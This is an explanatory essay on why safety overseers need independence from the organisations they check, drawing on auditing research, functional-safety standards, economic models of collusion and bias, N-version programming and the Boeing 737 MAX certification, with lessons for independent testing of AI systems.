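# Why overseers should be independent of those they oversee: the record in aviation, finance and other regulated fields, and what it means for AI

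## What does it mean for an overseer to be independent?

Independent oversight means that someone other than the builder of a dangerous system checks it, and that the builder does not control the checker. The principle is that whoever builds or runs such a system should not make the final decision about whether it is safe. Aviation, finance, nuclear power, offshore drilling and spaceflight each adopted some form of this principle, usually after a disaster, and it is now central to the debate over who should test advanced AI systems. It applies to honest and competent builders as well as careless ones, because people who have spent years on a system tend to overlook the same faults and have a stake in its success.

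Lawyers have a much older version, the maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which says that no one should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds it in the Code of the emperor Justinian and in Bonham's Case of 1610, where an English court held that a college of physicians could not be judge, minister and party at once when it punished people for practising medicine without a licence. Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the maxim in 1651. The first is that everyone presumably acts for their own benefit, so nobody is a fit arbitrator of their own dispute. The second is that even if someone were fit, the other side could claim the same privilege. For safety, the first reason matters more, because self-interest can make a judgement inaccurate.

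Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, criticizes the maxim as a half-truth. Many legislatures set their own members' pay, and judges rule on the limits of their own jurisdiction. Sometimes no impartial body exists to take over the decision, or the one that exists knows too little to decide well. Vermeule advises asking whether a conflict of interest can be avoided and, if it can, whether avoiding it would do more harm than good. His objection is strong in engineering, where the people who understand a system best are generally the people who built it. It is a good reason to treat an overseer's independence as a matter of degree.

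A legal judgment requires a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge, and no two of them can be the same person. The earliest writers on English law already took this for granted, according to D.E.C. Yale's *Iudex in Propria Causa* (1974). Safety oversight also has three parties. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the thing being overseen, such as an aircraft maker, a bank or an AI company. The overseer is any person, team, firm or agency whose job is to check the operator's work and report or act on what it finds. The third party is the public, including passengers, investors and people who live next to a plant, who rely on the overseer's verdict and cannot inspect the thing themselves. The overseer owes its verdict to the public, yet it gets most of its information, and often its fee, from the operator. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock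 markets, adopted a rule in 2000 called *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in which it described the auditor it wanted as one "whose only master is the investing public".

### Four jobs

Overseers may audit, certify, regulate or investigate accidents, and people often run these jobs together.

An auditor examines an operator's records and practices and reports on them, but "audit" means different things in different fields. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection such as emergency shutdown valves, an audit establishes whether people followed the safety procedures and whether the procedures suit their purpose. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group, notes that such an audit does not judge whether the system is safe. That judgement is made in a functional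 safety assessment, which draws on the audits and also considers whether the safety requirements were complete and sufficient. An operator could therefore pass an audit with a dangerous product. A financial audit is closer to an assessment, since the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts themselves.

A certifier declares that a product meets a stated standard. If the operator makes that declaration itself, this is called self-certification. Writing the standard is a separate job. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical and electronic equipment but does not certify products, leaving that to independent certification bodies, according to the foreword of its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025).

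Regulators have the legal power to set rules, refuse permission, order a halt and impose penalties. Accident investigators look for the causes of harm after it has happened. Those causes may include the regulator's own decisions, so investigators need to be independent of the regulator as well as the operator.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

An overseer is independent to the degree that its pay, career, information and conclusions are beyond the operator's control. Software engineers have worked out the most practical way of taking this apart. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, maintains a standard called IEEE 1012 for verification and validation, which means checking that software matches its specification and does what its users need. In an annex to an earlier edition, IEEE (2005) defined independent checking by three parameters.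 (IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition.)

Technical independence means the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools, or first test any they share with the developers, because a faulty shared tool can hide the same error from both groups.

Managerial independence means that the checkers work for an organisation separate from both the programme's developers and its managers. The checkers choose what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and programme managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

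Financial independence puts control of the checkers' budget outside the development organisation, so that nobody there can starve an inconvenient test of money.

An overseer can have one kind of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that answered to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. The committee judged the office managerially independent, but it was not financially independent, because the Shuttle programme paid for part of its checking. Its reporting line, meaning the people an overseer answers to and who decide its budget, pay and promotion, still ran partly through the programme it was checking.

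IEEE sorts the common arrangements into five forms according to how much of each kind of independence they keep.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
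| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff of the developer who work alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical form where a software error could kill people, make a mission fail, or cause large social or financial losses. The National Academies give the example of the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it.

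The two sources disagree about the modified form. IEEE counts it as financially independent because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Academies' committee was more doubtful, because the same part of the main contractor directs and funds both the checkers and the developers. The committee's reading seems safer, since a separate budget doesn't protect the checkers if the person who sets it decides to cut it.

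An overseer's distance from the work also has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the committee that independent checkers had caught errors everyone else would have missed, and that their mere presence made developers more careful. But it had also found that the further the checkers were from daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them. Internal checkers already know the system and can start at once. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) saw a similar tradeoff in AI, and wanted both internal and external evaluations. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) grants that a company assessing its own model has the best access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluations were more mature than external ones at the time. It adds that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be, and that they often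 keep the results private.

### More danger, more distance

In functional safety, how independent an overseer should be depends on how much harm a failure could do. The governing standard, IEC 61508, sets three levels of independence. A draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) defined an independent person as someone separate from the activities under assessment and without direct responsibility for them. Such a person could work in the same department as the designers. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations "by management and other resources".

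Engineers grade each protective function by its safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, with 4 for the functions that must work most reliably. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by a maker of industrial control systems, sets out the minimum for each level in the 2010 edition, which is still in force:

- SIL 1: an independent person.
- SIL 2: an independent person, though preferably an independent department.
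- SIL 3: an independent department, though preferably an independent organisation.
- SIL 4: an independent organisation and nothing less.

The 1997 draft has a parallel scale for the early and late stages of a project, based on the harm a failure could cause. An independent person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but an independent organisation is required if a failure could kill very many people. For the middle grades, IEC (1997) gives five reasons to choose the higher of the two available levels of independence: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology, and a lack of standardised features. All five describe a newly trained AI model fairly well, although the list was not written with such models in mind.

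The ladder allows some exceptions. In the 1997 text, a company may go below the recommended rung if it writes down its reasons. A note also allows a company's own unit to count as an independent organisation if it has the necessary skills and is separate from the developers in management and resources. A small firm, by contrast, may need to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. So the test is who controls the overseer's staff and money, and it matters little whether the overseer belongs to the same company. That is sensible, but it lets an operator argue that its own unit qualifies.

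The draft requires assessors to be independent and to have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. Even so, an assessment can be quite small. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text, describes one or two people who prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site and spot-check the main documents.

IEC is now tightening the scheme. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2025 draft has a new binding annex that sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many companies discover only late in a project that they fall short of the existing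 rules, when the assessors already sit inside the delivery team and the reporting lines are fixed. Intertek has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells independent assessments, but the mistake is easy to make.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

For financial auditors, the SEC understands independence as an objective and unbiased state of mind. Because nobody can observe an auditor's mind, the SEC's 2000 rule contains two tests. The test of independence in fact uses direct evidence of the auditor's state of mind. The test of independence in appearance uses outward circumstances, and an auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

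The SEC included the appearance of independence in its test because audits exist to let strangers rely on a company's accounts. If they do not believe the auditor, the audit does them little good even when every figure is right. The SEC also limited the test to how things would appear to a reasonable and fully informed investor, so that an outsider's vague suspicion does not disqualify anyone.

The SEC kept both tests when it amended its rules in 2020. It also lists forbidden ties between auditors and their clients, but has cautioned that avoiding them is necessary and not sufficient (SEC, 2022). Someone still has to examine the whole relationship and consider how a reasonable investor would see it.

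IEEE's three parameters are useful for judging an overseer's independence because outsiders can check most of them. Records show who approves the overseer's reports and who sets its budget, while it is harder to establish whether the overseer is privately unbiased.

### One bad result, four recipients

Suppose a company makes automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants. Three weeks before a delivery, a valve fails to close in 3 of 200 trials, which is more than the 1 in 100 the contract allows. Someone has to report that the valve failed the test.

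If that someone is a colleague on the design team, the project manager can delay the report by asking for a rerun after the delivery date. The team can soften "failed" to "needs further study" in review, before anyone outside has read the report. The manager who wants the delivery also writes the colleague's appraisal. The softening may not be deliberate. The National Academies' committee warned that embedded checkers may approve a faulty group decision without being aware of it.

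An internal safety department has its own head, so the project manager can no longer give the author orders, but can still delay test data or equipment. The executives above both of them can hold the report back so that nobody outside the company hears about the valve. They can also insist on milder wording, pass the author over for promotion or cut the department's budget. The budget may shrink without any ill will, since IEEE notes that a company under pressure tends to move money from checking to fixing development problems.

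A manufacturer that hires an outside firm to assess its valve cannot dismiss the engineer who writes the report. It can still delay the work by handing over documents late, and soften the report by narrowing the contract or disputing the draft. It can also give the next contract to another firm, and the engineer's employer knows that. If the chemical plant that uses the valve hires the firm instead, most of this power passes to the plant, which has good reason to want a valve that closes.

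A state regulator is the hardest of the four for the company to influence. The company can contest the finding or go to court, which takes time, and it can lobby for a gentler reading, but it has no say over the inspector's salary. Ministers and legislators have a say over the agency's budget and leadership, so a company with political friends can put pressure on the inspector through them. An inspector who hopes to work in the industry later also has a reason to be lenient. The regulator is the only recipient with legal power to forbid the delivery, but it can use that power only if it knows about the 3 failures in 200, and the company ran the test. Unless the law requires the company to report such results, or inspectors run their own trials, the company can delay the finding by keeping the results to itself.

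## Why do competent and honest organisations misjudge their own work?

An overseer is useful only if it finds a problem and then reports it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defines audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Accounting researchers still have little agreement on what audit quality means (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, *The State of Audit Quality*, 2025). *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other equates a better audit with greater assurance that the financial reports are good. DeAngelo's is more helpful for safety because it separates finding from reporting, which can fail for different reasons.

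The share of serious faults that the public hears about is the share an overseer finds multiplied by the share of those it reports. Suppose an expert finds 90% of the serious faults in a design but reports only half of them. The public then hears about 45% of the faults. If a less able overseer finds 60% and reports 95% of those, the public hears about 57%. To match that, the expert would have to report just over 63% of what it finds.

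An organisation that checks its own work often knows where to look, but a checker inside it may gain by keeping quiet, may sincerely interpret the evidence as the organisation does, or may have to meet a deadline as well as check safety. Any checker, inside or outside, may also share the designers' blind spots. These are four separate mechanisms that call for different remedies.

### The price of silence

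In 1986 the French economist Jean Tirole published a model of collusion inside organisations. In it, a principal owns the enterprise but cannot watch the work, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In safety oversight, the principal is the public (or the legislature acting for it), the agent is the operator, and the supervisor is the overseer.

The agent knows how favourable the working conditions are, but the principal does not. In good conditions the agent can reach the usual target with little effort, and keeps this benefit for as long as the principal believes that conditions were ordinary. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions were good and sometimes finds nothing. Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot forge proof but can hide it by claiming to have found nothing. If the supervisor has proof, the agent will therefore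 pay the supervisor to hide it, up to the full amount that the agent gains from keeping it secret.

To prevent bribery, the principal can reward the supervisor for producing the proof, by at least as much as the agent would pay to suppress it. It can also weaken the agent's incentives, which leaves the agent with less to hide. Tirole proved that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts under which no bribe is worth offering. Those contracts are expensive, though, so a supervisor who might take a bribe is worth less to the principal than an incorruptible one.

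Suppose a critical report would cost an aircraft maker $50 million in delays. The maker could offer the inspector up to that amount to bury the report, so the reward for filing it might have to exceed $50 million. No inspectorate pays rewards like that. It is more practical to make favours hard to deliver. If the law makes bribery so risky that each dollar the maker spends is worth only ten cents to the inspector, the necessary reward falls to $5 million. If the maker has no way to do the inspector a favour, an ordinary salary is enough.

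Another drawback of large rewards is that an inspector who earns a bounty for each fault can call a doubtful case a fault. Tirole's model excludes this by assuming that the supervisor cannot invent proof.

The favour can be legal, such as next year's contract, a promotion or a job offer, and nobody has to make a corrupt bargain. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that companies can choose auditors for their likely verdict and are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Lenient auditors could then keep more of their clients even if every auditor gave an honest opinion.

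An operator can also pay an overseer not to look, which leaves no suppressed finding for anyone to discover later. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and found that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This result is somewhat reassuring for routine inspections, but less so for slow and costly ones.

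The remedy for this mechanism is to take the overseer's pay, promotion and future employment out of the operator's hands.

### Sincere bias

Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, most auditors who approve bad accounts probably don't knowingly hide the truth. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that unconscious bias is far more common than intentional corruption. In what they call moral seduction, pressures build up gradually and professionals slant their conclusions without realising it.

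*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this on 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer sold memberships that lasted for years, or for life, and counted all the fees as income in the year of sale. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor in the company. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100.

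Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the participants were under little pressure, because the client existed only on paper and nobody had to justify an answer to it. They also had good reason to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the experiment had no neutral group, so it shows that the role changed the auditors' judgement but not which group judged better.

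A second experiment compared agents' valuations with an independent one. The researchers put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and everyone read the same information about the company. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million. After advising their own side, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the professors' figure. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

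The agents knew that their role might have affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, when those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to this private bias. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others hoped that their principal would reward them with future business. In a third experiment, every agent received the flat fee, but some never met their principals while others first chatted with them about their home towns and hobbies. The two sides again disagreed, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and how well the agents knew their principals made no significant difference. 57% of the agents bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were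 right.

Being on a side seems to have been enough to bias the agents. With only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, these experiments could easily have missed a real effect of money. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a flat fee makes an overseer neutral.

Several mental habits could produce such a bias. People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and examine unwelcome evidence more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and approving someone else's figures is most of an auditor's job. Moore and colleagues describe how small concessions might grow. In the first year, the auditor lets through a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting the first decision was doubtful. By the third, the accounts clearly break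 the rules, and the auditor hopes the client will correct them before the next audit. By the fourth, both are covering up the violations. This sequence is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, and the experiments did not test it.

Good character does not cure this kind of bias, because people can correct only the errors they notice. An accountant speaking for the profession told the SEC in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He may well have believed it. Professional codes tend to rely on the same confidence. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, the American accountants' institute acknowledged the pressures on its members but held that they could be independent enough for users to rely on them. Heavier penalties have a similar weakness, because they can deter someone who is choosing whether to lie,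 but a sincere auditor isn't making that choice. Penalties are also distant and uncertain, so they may influence an auditor less than the immediate anger of a client.

Disclosing an auditor's conflict of interest fails to protect investors because they can't tell how much to allow for it. A summary by Management And Accounting Web of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore makes this point, and adds that disclosure could make the auditor more biased. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) attributes this second effect to moral licence, in which people who have given a warning may feel free to pursue their own interests. The paper also considers whether other institutions, such as sanctions, could offset the harm, so disclosure may work better in combination with them than alone.

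The accounting scholar Nelson argued in 2006 for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming auditing. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson had a point about the data, because participants in the 2010 experiments did not risk a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, as real auditors do. The experiments are good evidence that affiliation can bias an honest judgement and that people underestimate this bias in themselves, but poor evidence of how large it is in a real audit.

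The remedy is for the overseer to work for someone who wants an accurate answer, which means changing who instructs the overseer as well as who pays. Moore and colleagues note that people in laboratory research reason more self-critically when they must answer to experts they respect and whose opinions they cannot easily guess. They also favour changing the audit firm on a fixed schedule, so that the new firm has no earlier decisions to defend.

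### Work that is hard to measure

An organisation can neglect safety even if nobody in it is bribed or biased. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. Its leading example is the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and would drill the basic skills covered by the tests instead.

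Suppose a manager spends t₁ hours a week on output and t₂ hours on safety, and the personal burden of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total. An extra hour earns the manager α₁ if it goes to output and α₂ if it goes to safety. The hour is equally burdensome either way, so the manager will divide the time between the two tasks only if α₁ = α₂. If the company cannot measure safety work, it cannot pay for it, and α₂ is zero. The manager will then spend all of the time on output if there is any bonus for it, however small.

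If the company sets α₁ to zero as well and pays a fixed wage, the manager no longer gains by favouring either task and can divide the time as the company asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so the manager will still work for a fixed wage. They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when output is easy to measure and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for attention.

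Output and schedule are usually the measurable side of this conflict. Everyone can see a late delivery the next morning, but a careless inspection can look just like a careful one for years, because even a dangerous design works on most days. Real managers care about safety, so they are unlikely to drop it altogether, as the simple model predicts they would, but a bonus, a deadline or an impatient board will still push them in that direction. The same pressure acts on a whole department or agency if its superiors count what it produces but cannot count the accidents it prevents.

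A company could abolish bonuses for output, but few would want to. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other solution is to make one person responsible for each task, and to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then offer strong incentives in the first job without harming the second. Applied to safety, this means production staff can have targets as long as the people who check them have none and answer to someone outside production.

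Separating oversight from production has limits. Some safety work can't be separated from design, because engineers make decisions that affect safety in every drawing, and an overseer can catch only some of the bad ones later. An overseer who gets no credit for output also has little reason ever to approve anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem, in which workers who own the machine they use may treat it too cautiously and produce too little. Someone above both the production staff and the overseer still has to weigh safety against output, and may also be under pressure to deliver. But that person has to answer the overseer's written objection, which a manager doing both jobs would never have had to write.

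### Two checkers, one mistake

The remaining mechanism would affect even people with no stake in the result. Engineers have long hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. Its appeal depends on the assumption that independent teams will make different mistakes, so that two versions will rarely fail on the same input.

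In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

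Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

Programs written in different states still had failures in common. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. This pair was an extreme case, and many other pairs had no failures in common.

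Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either error. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, which suggests that some parts are easy to get wrong. Testing may also remove the unusual errors and leave the common ones.

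Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, and most of their programmers had little professional experience, so they were careful not to conclude that N-version programming never works. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Their narrow conclusion that people who work separately do not necessarily fail independently is hard to dispute. N-version programming has attracted new interest because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), though AI models may have correlated errors too.

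A simple formula shows how much protection a second checker adds. Suppose one checker misses a problem with probability a and the other with probability b. If their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is

ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

The first term, ab, is the chance that both checkers would miss the problem if they erred independently. The second is the extra risk from correlated errors, where both tend to err on the same cases. If each checker is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the standard deviations of the scores are √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)). Their product times r is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds ab.

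If each checker misses 10% of problems and r = 0, they will both miss the same 1% of problems, so adding the second checker cuts missed problems by a factor of ten. If r = 0.5, they will both miss 5.5%, so the second checker cuts missed problems by less than half. Correlation does relatively more damage when each checker is very reliable, because ab, the rate at which independent checkers would both miss a problem, is then tiny. The extreme pair in Knight and Leveson's experiment had a correlation of about 0.59 by this formula, and they failed together roughly a thousand times more often than independence would predict.

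Nobody can measure r and correct for it where failures matter most and are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical software needs. Without established independence, agreement between two checkers is weak evidence. Some engineers had proposed testing safety-critical programs by running two versions and accepting any answer on which both agreed, but that method misses every fault the two versions share.

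The remedy is deliberate variety. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers do not rely on luck to achieve this. They work out how several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. An overseer can do something similar by using different test methods from the designers, gathering its own data and hiring people with different training.

### Different pay and different methods

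Having the overseer paid and directed by a body with no stake in the product addresses the first three mechanisms. The operator then has few favours to offer, the overseer has no reason to take sides, and no delivery target competes with the safety check.

None of this addresses r. Suppose a valve passes all 200 of its maker's trials in a heated workshop but sticks in frost. A colleague, an outside firm and a state inspector who read the same test report will all approve the valve, no matter who pays them, but a technician who puts it in a freezer will find the fault. Separation can make shared errors more likely, because outsiders who don't know a system well may depend more on the operator's account of it. So the overseer also needs the right to collect its own data, and enough money and skill to run tests that the operator did not design.

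## What happened when an aircraft maker's own staff certified its aircraft?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before it carries passengers. The agency has the legal power to do all the checking itself, but leaves most of the checking to the aircraft makers' employees. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in this way in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

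### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An aircraft maker first applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, and agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply. A new version of an old aircraft does not have to meet every current rule, because the FAA can accept older ones for parts the maker has not changed. Some of the rules for the MAX dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review panel after the crashes, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

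The maker then writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that the design meets each rule. It analyses what would happen if each system failed, and tests the systems on the ground and in the air. Later the FAA authorises official test flights, and a separate FAA board decides what training pilots will need. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

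An aircraft maker has to show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under delegation, the FAA authorises some of the maker's employees to make that finding on its behalf. The FAA remains responsible for the result, which distinguishes delegation from self-certification. It can also choose to make any finding itself.

The FAA has delegated certification findings for more than 50 years. Before 2005, it appointed individual engineers, some employed by the maker and some working as independent consultants, and each had a regular contact at the FAA. That year it changed to a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which it authorises a company, and an experienced company can choose the individuals with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation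 and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's engineers, partly because the FAA wanted to field fewer questions.

The new system weakened the reporting line to the FAA. It did not create the financial conflict of interest, because many individual designees had also drawn their salaries from the maker. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

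### Why delegate at all?

Boeing's engineers know far more about a new Boeing aircraft than anyone at the FAA can. Most aviation authorities delegate certification work for this reason, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told a Senate hearing that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

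Delegation also coincided with a good safety record. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the ODA system was fully in place. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. But better engines, pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to the low death rate, so it is weak evidence of how well delegated engineers were catching design faults.

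Elwell's estimate is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but the FAA could have supervised it better for far less money. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There was one engineer for about every 62 authorized representatives, and the engineers also had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA oversight of delegated companies often identified paperwork errors rather than threats to critical systems.

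In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's staff objected to a plan to move resources from checks before certification to audits afterwards. They argued that later audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. They also said it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a large financial incentive would always judge its own compliance correctly.

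In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The ODA system was meant to leave routine, low-risk work to the maker so the FAA could concentrate on new and critical features. On the MAX, the FAA also delegated safety documents for new flight-control software.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS and what the FAA knew

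The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots and read only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

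In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that any of the representatives told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents.

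Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a meeting in June 2013, Boeing risked "a greater certification and training impact" if it emphasised that MCAS was a new function. The staff decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the staff had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, leaving out the decision about what to tell outsiders.

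Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version that also worked at low speed, where test flights had shown a handling problem near a stall. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone badly. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the software failed.

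Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials responsible for training agreed, unaware that Boeing had just made the system stronger. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The FAA office overseeing Boeing did not know about the redesign either, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans. FAA test pilots in another office knew, because the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell their colleagues.

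Some of Boeing's authorized representatives noticed the dangers of MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot struggled against repeated MCAS activations, a representative raised concerns about the activations and about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues explained the concerns away, and Boeing made only minor adjustments after concluding there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody reported the concerns to the FAA.

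On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had regained control after the same fault by cutting power to the stabiliser, but the captain had not recorded this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (Insurance Journal, 2021).

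### Pressure on both sides

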